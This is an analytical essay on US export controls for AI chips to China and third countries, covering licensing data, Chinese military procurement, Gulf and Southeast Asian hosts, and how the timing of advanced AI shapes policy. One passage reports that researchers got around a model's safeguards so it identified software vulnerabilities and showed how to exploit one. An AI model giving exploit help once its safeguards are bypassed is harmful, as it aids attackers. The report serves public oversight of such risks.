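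Companies that are not on the list can have closer military ties than those that are. RedState, citing research by The New York Times and the intelligence firm Strider Technologies, describes an April application to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service in Hong Kong. The buyer's parent belongs to a company that also owns 80% of a manufacturer of parts for Chinese radars and missiles, including intercontinental ones. The application was not among the 21 that BIS approved, but Lau and colleagues report a Times finding that the approved buyers and server assemblers also included firms tied to suppliers of China's military.

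Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application they filed, according to the committee. A seller has little reason to write anything else, and a rating that never varies can't help officials decide which sales to examine more closely.

### What the Chinese military buys

The best direct evidence comes from the Chinese military's tenders and contract notices. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a study by Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified 97 AI chips that military units and state defence companies had ordered in public purchase records from 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of them, and the study found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. The military usually bought through Chinese resellers, so the American designers may not have known who the customer was.

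The purchases continued after the controls began. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips. One army unit in Wuxi had asked for three A100s and later for a single H100.

These numbers may be tiny because the army needs few chips, or because it buys most of them in secret. China does not publish its classified purchases, and 97 chips are too few to show how many the army owns. The published purchases do show that military buyers preferred American chips when they could get them, at least in 2020, before Huawei's best chips were available.

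A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, examined the Chinese military's suppliers using more than 2,800 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership. This makes it hard to screen buyers by name. A small software company with an army contract is unlikely to apply for a shipment of H200s, but it can rent time on chips that Alibaba or Tencent bought legally.

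The army also uses the models that commercial laboratories publish. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek's models, and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The tenders show that military units want products built on these models, but not whether the products work or matter in combat.

### How a commercial chip can help an army

An H200 needs a lot of power and cooling, so nobody is likely to put one in a missile or a small drone. Weapons carry much smaller processors, which the limits on data-centre chips mostly don't cover. Data-centre chips are used earlier, for instance to train the software that lets a drone recognise a tank. This software can be far smaller than a leading language model, so a developer may need only a few dozen chips to train it.

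Running a large model for planners, analysts or hackers takes more compute, but still not much by national standards. Moonshot recommends 64 H20s for each copy of Kimi K3, so an army that wanted 100 copies would need about 6,400 such chips, or 0.7% of the number BIS approved. Even if controls kept 99% of the approved chips from military use, the remaining 1% could be enough to run those copies.

The Chinese army may not need to use the licensed chips to benefit from them. Suppose Tencent trained a model on its H200s, kept the army out of its data centre, and published the model's weights. An army laboratory could download the weights and run the model on Huawei chips. Tencent would have obeyed every condition of its licence, because those conditions cover the chips, not the models trained on them.

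Commercial research is even harder to separate from military use. A method that a company develops to recognize products in shaky phone videos can also help recognize vehicles in drone footage. A military contractor may not use the method until years later, so an inspector visiting the company during the research would see only engineers working on a shopping app.

Checks on buyers can stop an army from taking over licensed chips but not from benefiting from them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that Chinese buyers had to accept inspections as a condition of purchase, according to FDD (2026). He did not say whether any inspections had taken place.

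### If the army needs few chips

Some opponents of chip bans use these facts to argue against the bans. If the army needs only a few thousand chips, they argue, it will get them whatever Washington does, and a ban on commercial sales will mostly hurt civilians. Jensen Huang made a version of this argument on CNN in July 2025, saying that China's military would not rely on American technology, because the United States could cut it off at any time, and that China already had plenty of computing power for its armed forces.

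Huang's claim about reliance fits poorly with the procurement records, since military buyers kept asking for Nvidia's chips after the controls began. His point about quantity is much stronger. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If the army wanted 20,000 of them, it would need 0.7% of the total, or 1.4% if American controls cut the total in half. Beijing could supply the army first, leaving companies and universities to bear the shortage.

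This could change if armies came to need AI on a much larger scale. Patel's million AI hackers, for instance, would take far more than 20,000 chips, so a national shortage would limit the army too. Today's tenders show no demand on that scale, though an army would probably not reveal it publicly.

So the military argument for banning commercial sales is weak if the aim is to keep chips from China's army. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military* reports that when the United States first restricted Nvidia's sales in 2022, it told the company that it wanted to address the risk of military uses and users. For that purpose, strict limits on who may use the chips would cost much less than a general ban and might work about as well.

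But many supporters of a ban have a different aim, which is to stay ahead of China in AI as a whole. Mast said in February 2026, "We want to get to the point of no Chinese military end-users", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026). Taken alone, that statement supports screening buyers. The month before, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), he had argued that AI helps to improve other AI, so that "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead". This argument covers all of China's AI and would apply even if the Chinese army never used an American chip.

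On this second view, it doesn't matter that the army uses only a small share of China's chips. The army gets many of its models from commercial laboratories, so better laboratories give it better models. It also gains from a stronger economy, as in Gowa's theory. The policy then works by harming Chinese companies, so pointing out that harm does not refute it. But the case for the policy then depends on how much Chinese AI would improve with extra chips, which remains uncertain.

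The law's wording allows both views. Congress wrote of military "potential", which is broader than military use and could include the strength of a country's AI industry. But if "potential" included everything that makes an economy stronger, the test would also cover tractors and power stations, and the instruction to restrict exports only as far as necessary would mean very little.

The two views also lead people to look for different things in the licensing records. Someone who wants to keep chips from the Chinese military should look first at buyers with military ties and at who rents those buyers' machines. If the goal is to preserve the overall American lead, the 607,868 chips approved for companies not on the Pentagon's list should be just as worrying.

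## Which third countries should host AI infrastructure

The licensing records published by Congress cover chips bound for China. American AI chips hosted in friendly countries can also help an adversary, so the US government has to decide how far to trust those countries.

A host may let Chinese companies rent its data centres, or fail to notice when someone ships the chips onward. It may also expose trained models to theft. A developer that serves users from Abu Dhabi has to keep a copy of its model there as a file. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 consists of 2.8 trillion numbers. If each number takes up four bits, the whole model takes up 1.4 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Someone who stole an unpublished model of that size would get the benefit of its training without owning the chips used for it.

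An enemy could also bomb the data center, or a new government could seize it. Even a loyal host gains leverage, because an American company with a fifth of its compute in one country will hesitate to offend the government that supplies its electricity. American companies still want to build abroad because some hosts offer power, land and money that are scarce at home.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could import advanced chips with few restrictions, while countries under a US arms embargo could get almost none. All other countries, including Poland, Israel, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Singapore, faced a cap on chip imports.

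Each capped country had a basic allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Washington offered to double this for governments that aligned their export controls with America's. Trusted operators could go further:

- A company based in the United States or a close ally could apply to build in most countries without a licence for each shipment. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half at home.
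- A company based in a capped country could apply to install up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027.

Under the rule, an American company with a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia and up to 250,000 across all the capped countries. Both kinds of operator had to meet US government standards for cyber, physical and staff security. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

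A worldwide rule is harder to evade by moving between countries than a list of suspect countries. When Washington restricted sales to China, chips went to Southeast Asia instead, and Chinese companies rented computing power there. In response, the November 2026 rule requires licences for five named countries and lets the Commerce Secretary add others, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). But each addition is likely to come after the trade has moved again. Under the Diffusion Rule, a smuggler would have gained less by moving from Malaysia to the Philippines, because both had caps. The caps would also have kept the largest training clusters in countries Washington trusted and given operators elsewhere a reason to accept US security conditions.

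Much of the AI Diffusion Rule's burden would have fallen on friendly countries, including the 17 of the European Union's 27 members that were in the capped group. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) describes considerable resistance from allies and American industry. When BIS abandoned the rule, it criticized it for giving partners "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

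Critics also feared that capped countries would turn to China. The rule never took effect, so nobody can check this. It was unlikely in the short term, since Huawei could not meet demand at home and few of these countries wanted 50,000 H100s. The fear was more reasonable for the Gulf states, which wanted far more, and for the 2030s, when Huawei may have chips to spare. A government that Washington has publicly ranked below its neighbours also has a reason to keep a second supplier, even if its cap is generous.

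BIS announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It promised a replacement, which took 18 months. *Throwing Away The Toaster*, an export lawyer's article in Mondaq, compared this to throwing out a worn toaster that still made toast before buying another. Dropping the rule left open some renting of compute to Chinese developers that it would have restricted. The November 2026 rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule but brought back some of its ideas, including licences for countries that are not adversaries and easier terms for American operators.

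### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration worried instead that other countries would build on Chinese technology if America sold them too little. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, which asks companies to form groups and offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications.

Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* reports that officials presume an AI export package has enough American content if at least 51% of its hardware value comes from the United States. Foreign companies can take part unless they are located in China or under Chinese ownership or control. Approved packages go into a government catalogue, and their sellers get introductions to foreign officials, priority in licence reviews and help in seeking federal finance. Sellers still need export licences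 where the rules require them.

After the 30 June deadline, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications. The department had selected participants by 17 November, according to India New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative* (2026). Shortly before, Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* reported that more than two dozen American companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, would become "national champions".

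These companies need little help finding customers while chips are scarce. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could become a way of approving deals that industry would make anyway. The programme could do more good where a government is seriously considering a Chinese supplier, and the official terms favour proposals for such markets. A fair test would be to count the buyers who had a Chinese offer but chose an American supplier because of American finance or a faster licence.

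The programme judges the security of each package separately, whereas the Diffusion Rule limited the total compute each country could receive. Ten packages that each look safe could therefore give one small country more American compute than US officials intended.

### The Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have cheap energy and plenty of money to invest. They still needed licences for chips after the Diffusion Rule ended, because an older rule already required them for most of the Middle East. Washington would now handle those licences by negotiating each country's supply, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. The article also notes that Nvidia and AMD announced large Saudi deals during President Trump's visit to the region in May 2025.

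On the same trip, Trump and the UAE's president announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, more than two and a half times the capacity OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of 2025. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for two companies, the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements.

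If each of those chips counts as one B300, 35,000 of them come to about 1.9 billion TPP. That is more than twice the basic allocation the Diffusion Rule would have given the UAE through 2027, but well under half of what G42 could have installed as a trusted operator. The old rule might have let G42 buy more chips, so the big difference is in the conditions. The Diffusion Rule would have made them public and the same for every applicant, whereas under the new approach each government negotiates its own.

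Both companies are close to their countries' rulers. The UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, and the Saudi crown prince chairs Humain. Both countries have also had ties to Chinese technology. G42 used Huawei equipment and owned a stake in ByteDance. Under American pressure, it promised to remove the equipment and said it had sold its Chinese holdings. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments. That year a fund owned by Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, invested in the Chinese developer Zhipu, which the United States later put on its Entity List.

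These ties show that Gulf rulers like to deal with both sides, but also that Washington can change what they do, at least while they want chips that only American companies can supply. G42 gave up Chinese suppliers and investments to get those chips. It is most likely to keep its promise while it is waiting for the next shipment.

The war with Iran showed that data centres in the Gulf are vulnerable to physical attack. In March 2026, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another strike damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain. A large data centre is easy to find and cannot be moved, and an attacker can disable it by cutting the power or cooling, without destroying the chips. Iran would gain no compute by hitting the Abu Dhabi campus, but the United States and its partners could lose a lot of it in one night. That potential loss grows as American companies move more AI work to the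 Gulf.

### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia became a major host partly because Singapore ran short of space and electricity. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and allowed only limited growth after 2022, so operators built across the strait in Johor. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Oracle together announced more than $10 billion of investment in Malaysia. The country gets construction work, electricity sales and tax revenue, though a finished data centre employs few people for its cost.

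Singapore earns more from the companies that do business there than from hosting data centres. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there. Most of the gap is legitimate, because many multinationals pay for equipment in Singapore and install it elsewhere. But this also makes it harder for officials to track where chips end up.

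Singapore and Malaysia have tightened their oversight. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging they had lied to suppliers about who would use servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. The authorities said Singapore does not have to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but would act against anyone who used deception to get around them. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice to export or transship advanced American AI chips.

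Malaysia went further in November 2026, days before the US rule on rented compute. Its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much power they use, according to The Vanguard USA. Comparing the two figures could help regulators spot missing chips. Ten thousand H200s draw up to seven megawatts before cooling, so if a site reported importing that many but used only three megawatts, regulators would have reason to ask why. The chips might be idle, awaiting installation, or diverted to China. The figures would not show who was renting the chips, which is the main focus of the November rule.

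The new duty still gives Malaysia something to offer Washington, because BIS will consider a country's own enforcement when it reviews licences. The Commerce Department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations.

Malaysia has more to lose than Singapore because it hosts more computing power. If large Chinese tenants leave Johor, data centre operators there must replace them or write off part of their investment. American cloud companies can take some of the space, since the country licence exempts qualifying American buyers. This could leave Malaysia with much the same income but more dependent on a few American companies. Singapore's reputation for enforcing contracts and punishing fraud would help it keep the headquarters and the billing.

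### The letter that cut off Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the United States showed its allies how quickly it could withdraw their access to AI. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company by letter to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person in any country, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on a copy of the letter.

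The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

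The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic later said that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic's tests found that several older models could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it named the models, so others could try to repeat the tests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another explanation, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That account has a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

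On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models.

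The government could probably do this again. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that the letter relied partly on a power to require licences where an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence user, and calls it novel to treat access to a running model as an export. By Mondaq's account, the letter did not rely on the export classification for model weights, so the later repeal of that classification makes no difference. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

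### What the allies learned

The order made no exception for allies, and customers had no notice. European politicians reacted within days. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control, according to Fortune (2026). Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, accepted that Washington was right to take security seriously, but said Europe could not keep building on access that "can be switched off overnight by a foreign government", as Techstrong IT reports.

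Replacing American models would be difficult. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, was reportedly seeking $3.5 billion, about a twentieth of what Anthropic had raised in May. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* suggests countries may turn to Chinese AI instead. Open models are attractive because nobody can recall them, but they are weaker at some tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from publishing their next models.

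Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, at great expense despite decades of alliance. If the comparison holds, allies will pay for some duplication even if Washington never sends another letter. So far the evidence is mostly speeches and plans, and an interruption of less than three weeks may not be enough to change what companies buy.

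The episode also affects the choice between selling chips and renting them out. A government that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it in one evening. If it had owned a few thousand chips, it could have run an open model the next morning. Washington prefers forms of supply that it can cut off, but its allies now have a good reason to avoid them and to ask for chips on their own soil.

### Criteria for trusting a host

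When the US government decides where American chips may go, it can ask who owns the site, whether the host country's law constrains its rulers and punishes smugglers, and how well the site is protected. It can also ask who rents the chips, where the host's interests lie, and what the United States could still withdraw if it had misjudged the host.

| Criterion | UAE and Saudi Arabia | Malaysia and Singapore |
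|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Companies close to the rulers; American operators at some sites | Private and foreign operators, some with Chinese origins |
| Law | Rulers can make and keep promises quickly, but courts cannot easily hold them to one | Singapore has strong courts; Malaysia's chip permits and disclosure duties are recent |
| Security | Strict conditions on approved chips; sites within reach of Iranian drones | Little threat of attack; serious risk of diversion |
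| Customers | G42 and Humain must report to Washington | Large Chinese tenants in Johor |
| Alignment | Military partners of the United States that also trade with China | Both avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing |
| Ability to revoke | Future chips and American-run services | The same, but large tenants may already have the compute they need |

Adding the rows into a total score would be a mistake, because one serious failure can outweigh the rest. A Gulf site with perfect records is still a poor place for the only copy of anything important, because drones could hit it. Johor is much safer from drones, but a site there is still a poor choice if its tenant is the company the export controls were meant to stop.

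A country's suitability also depends on what the chips will be used for. Running published models for local banks and hospitals is reasonable in all four countries, because there are no secret weights to steal and an interruption would mostly hurt local users. Training a frontier model or storing its unpublished weights requires a much stricter standard, which neither the Gulf nor Johor meets today. Singapore comes closest, but it has little room for data centres of that size.

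The ability to revoke access deserves the most weight, since owners, customers and governments can all change after the chips arrive. Exporters must now warn a foreign data centre that it will need US permission if it later starts serving restricted customers on a large scale, according to the National Law Review. That requirement is easier to enforce when the host is still waiting for more chips. If the Commerce Department sent G42's 35,000 chips in four equal batches, with an inspection before each, a host that broke its promises after the first batch would be left with only 8,750 chips. If it sent all of them at once, it would have no more chips to withhold until G42 wanted the next generation.

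## How the answer depends on when advanced AI arrives

A government that sends chips in batches can stop after the first one, but officials must still judge how much harm that batch could do. Ten thousand H200s in Shanghai might matter a great deal if AI transformed warfare in 2028, but they would hardly matter if it did so in 2045, because nobody would still be running them. People therefore disagree about supplying chips partly because they disagree about when advanced AI will arrive.

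### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

As President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead over China. In January 2026 he made a more conditional argument in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs article written with Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) ask three questions. Will progress lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people and can improve itself, or will it level off for a long time? Will rivals find breakthroughs easy to copy? Is China racing to the frontier, or planning to imitate what others build?

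Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds. For the four in which China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman judge chip controls roughly as follows:

| | Breakthroughs are hard to copy | Breakthroughs are easy to copy |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches superintelligence | Tighten controls as far as officials can enforce them | Useless if China has good chips of its own; otherwise they buy some time |
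| AI levels off | Still valuable for slowing China, if they don't hinder American sales elsewhere | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful |

In this scheme, the ease of copying matters about as much as superintelligence does. Chinese developers copy quickly. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts their best models about six and a half months behind American ones, but says they could not keep up without American help.

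Brookings' reply, *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026), accepts that a chip blockade might have made sense if superintelligence was a few years away and needed chips that only America had. But it argues that AI progress has stalled and that the leading models have become commodities, which differ mainly in price and ease of use. In that case, strict controls mostly shut American suppliers out of the world's biggest chip market, and Trump's decision to allow H200 sales under conditions was a step in the right direction.

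The conclusion also depends on copying being easy, since Sullivan and Feldman would keep controls if progress plateaued but copying were hard. Brookings also thinks copying is easy, and cites Zhipu's GLM-5 as a strong model that relied entirely on Chinese chips. DePue's later study of model weights gives some reason to doubt that GLM-5 used only Chinese chips. The weights of the newest Zhipu model he could read were consistent with the use of Nvidia's Hopper chips, though that model may not have been GLM-5.

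More recent evidence has also weakened the case for a plateau. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview. Anthropic says Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic gains from such claims, but Rhodium Group, a research firm that sells no models, published a similar view on 2 December. Its *Recursive Self-Denial* says that AI cannot yet build its successor without human help but may be able to soon.

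### Two dates

The argument is easier to test by comparing the year AI becomes decisive with the year China can make enough good chips for itself. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from a law-and-economics centre, made an early version of this comparison. It contrasted Amodei, who expected very powerful AI within two or three years, with the technology writer Ben Thompson, who thought denying China chips would mainly create a competitor. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis combined the two views, predicting that the restrictions would lead China to win in the long run unless AI did something important in the short run.

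Suppose China would supply itself from 2036 if it could keep buying American chips, and from 2033 if the United States refused to sell them:

| AI becomes decisive in | China's position if the US sells | China's position if the US refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Has a large stock of American chips | Is short of chips |
| 2034 | Still needs American chips | Makes all the chips it needs |
| 2040 | Makes all the chips it needs | Makes all the chips it needs |

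If AI becomes decisive in 2029, denial limits China's chip supply when it matters, and having China's factories ready three years early changes the outcome little. If AI becomes decisive in 2040, denial no longer affects China's supply, and the United States has given up years of sales and faced a stronger competitor since 2033.

Denial does worst if the decisive year comes after China would be supplying its own chips under denial but before it would be doing so under continued sales. In 2034 the United States could still cut China off from new chips if it had kept selling them, but not if it had refused to sell, because China would already be supplying itself. Denial carries this risk only to the extent that it speeds up Chinese chipmaking. Beijing has been limiting H200 imports to protect its own chipmakers, so the gap between the two dates may be much shorter than three years.

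China also won't become self-sufficient quickly. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that chips a quarter as efficient as Western ones are still better for inference where electricity costs less than a quarter as much. This is unconvincing at today's prices, because cheap electricity helps an inefficient chip compete only if the chip is cheap too. An H200 running all year uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, which cost roughly $490 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the chip costs about $27,000.

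Rhodium Group replaces the single date with two speeds at which Chinese chip production might grow. It compares strict enforcement with a deal-making policy that lets Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud companies. The figures are the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese companies:

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese growth | 2030, fast Chinese growth |
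|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-making | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If Chinese production grows at the same speed under either policy, and American compute is also the same, strict enforcement leaves China in 2030 with about 30% of the compute it would have under deal-making if that growth is slow, and 60% if it is fast. But if enforcement is the reason Chinese production grows fast, the fair comparison is between deal-making with slow growth and enforcement with fast growth. Both give the United States a 5 to 1 lead in compute in 2030, but in 2027 its lead is 12 to 1 under enforcement and 7 to 1 under deal-making. So even on this assumption, which favours the case for selling, enforcement benefits the United States if AI becomes decisive before about 2030.

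### If no year is decisive

AI might instead become steadily more useful, with no moment at which the leader wins. Anthropic says that calling the competition a race wrongly suggests there is a finish line. Jensen Huang told CNN in 2025 that he didn't think it mattered in the end who got there first (Woodhouse, *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*).

In this case the government must add up gains and losses over many years. Suppose denial benefits the United States by 10 units a year for six years, then harms it by 5 units a year for the next fifteen through lost sales and stronger competition. The gains total 60 and the losses 75, so denial is a mistake. But if the government counts each year for about 5% less than the year before, the gains are worth about 51 and the losses about 39, so denial is the better choice. The answer depends on the size of the annual effects and on how much the government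 cares about the 2040s.

Anthropic can reject the idea of a finish line and still think the next two years are vital, because it expects a lead to grow as AI helps with research. If early gains compound like this, the third case resembles one with an early decisive date, unless Chinese developers can copy the results within months.

### What forecasters expect

AI developers predict the earliest arrival dates. ICLE reports that Amodei predicted "super powerful AI" by 2026 or 2027. In May 2026, Anthropic said it expected transformative AI, which it describes as a "country of geniuses in a data center", by 2028. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reports that Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving", meaning self-improving AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field.

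Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by ICLE, noted that AI chief executives had been saying "two years" for a while and had their own incentives. He added a few years to their forecasts to get about 2030 or slightly later.

The skeptics give later and vaguer dates. ICLE says they expect truly significant advances to take perhaps ten years or more, which from 2025 would mean 2035 at the earliest. Brookings gives no year for superintelligence, by which it means models that substantially surpass people in all cognitive tasks.

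For chip policy, the date that matters is when AI could give a country a decisive military advantage, which these milestones don't quite measure. A system that found flaws in an enemy's military networks could provide that advantage even if it were mediocre at legal work. But an army might take years to make good use of a data centre full of genius-level AI. The relevant date could therefore be earlier than the skeptics predict or later than Anthropic predicts.

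### Waiting, and what it costs

A government that doesn't know the date can refuse to sell now and change its mind later, but it can't get chips back. Suppose selling a batch today would earn the United States 10, and would cost it 40 if AI became decisive while the chips were still useful. Waiting three years to find out would cut the earnings to 8. If the chance of an early decisive date is 20%:

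Selling now = 10 − (0.2 × 40) = 2

Waiting = 0.8 × 8 = 6.4

Selling now looks worthwhile on its own, but waiting is better by 4.4. That difference is the option value of waiting, which is the value of deciding after learning more.

Lost customers can also be hard to get back. If Chinese companies switched to Huawei for good during those three years, later sales might earn only 2. Waiting would then be worth 1.6, and selling now would be slightly better. Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s after three years of American restrictions, which suggests that customers do come back, though Beijing might not let them.

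*The Jensen Huang Panic*, a December 2026 column in the Hindustan Times, favors building long-term technological leadership over exploiting a temporary advantage. The columnist recalls worrying with a Clinton administration export official that China might use the PlayStation 2 to model nuclear explosions, but nothing terrible followed. A government can tolerate some false alarms if each does little harm, but a long ban on AI chips does far more harm than keeping a games console off the market would have.

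Chips also become outdated, which limits the harm from selling them by mistake. If the speed of the best chip keeps doubling every 1.4 years, the best chip of 2026 will do less than a quarter of the work of a new one in 2029, and about 1% in 2035. Nobody can recall a chip once it is sold, which is a serious objection to selling if AI becomes decisive soon but a weak one if that is a decade away. Chipmaking machines stay useful for longer, so the later AI becomes decisive, the more they matter relative to chips.

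This depreciation is less comforting because old chips can hold their value in a shortage, as Hopper chips have on the rental market, and because the work done on them lasts. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the United States tightened its controls in 2023.

A ban on new chips might take a year or two to affect Chinese models, because companies would keep the chips they had and training takes months. To have an effect in 2028, a ban would have to start in 2026 or 2027, before anyone could be sure it was necessary. Sullivan and Feldman therefore want intelligence agencies to watch for early signs, such as the pace of progress and how quickly rivals copy new abilities. They also favour reversible policies. A ban passed by Congress is harder to reverse than a BIS rule, which is a disadvantage if AI progress turns out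 to have plateaued.

Slowing AI down on purpose would delay the decisive year. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks. In the earlier example, a two-year delay would move the decisive year from 2029 to 2031, when China would still be short of chips, but a five-year delay would move it to 2034, when denial does worst. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead over China would be enough to allow a delay.

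### Policies that could survive either date

Thompson would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and drop those on chips. Equipment controls delay China's ability to supply its own chips, which helps the United States no matter when AI becomes decisive. His plan is weakest if that happens early, because China could buy large numbers of chips just before they mattered most. A cap on total sales would reduce that risk.

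Better enforcement also makes sense under either forecast. In Rhodium Group's view, both policies it examines depend on first stopping smuggling and unregulated renting, because the United States cannot deny China compute or use it as leverage while China can get American chips in other ways.

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is indecision rather than a deliberate hedge, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either policy. Beijing would keep building its own industry, and the United States would get neither the full revenue from sales nor the full lead from denial.

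### Which positions depend on the date

The case for denial is the most sensitive to timing: it is strong if AI becomes decisive in 2028 but weak if that happens in 2045. The narrower case for keeping chips from the Chinese army depends less on timing, because the army can already use today's models.

The case for selling is stronger if advanced AI arrives later, because the expected effects on software habits and world standards take years to develop. Huang may not care who develops advanced AI first, but if it proves decisive soon, there would be too little time for the benefits he expects. David Sacks's position is harder to reconcile with any date. 80,000 Hours reports that he has said America is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", while supporting sales of all but the newest chips.

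The argument that denying chips to adversaries could provoke conflict also gets stronger as advanced AI gets closer. For some critics of the controls, the arrival date makes no difference. alesziegler, in *alesziegler’s quick takes*, would ease the controls whether timelines are short or long, partly because he is not at all confident that superintelligence built in a democracy would be good for humanity.

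The case for limited supply depends least on when advanced AI arrives. AI Frontiers' proposal to hold the American lead at 8 or 9 to 1 includes no estimate of when AI will become decisive, and officials could tighten or loosen the ratio as they learned more. But they would still have to choose a starting ratio, and someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 would choose a much higher one than someone who expects it in 2050.
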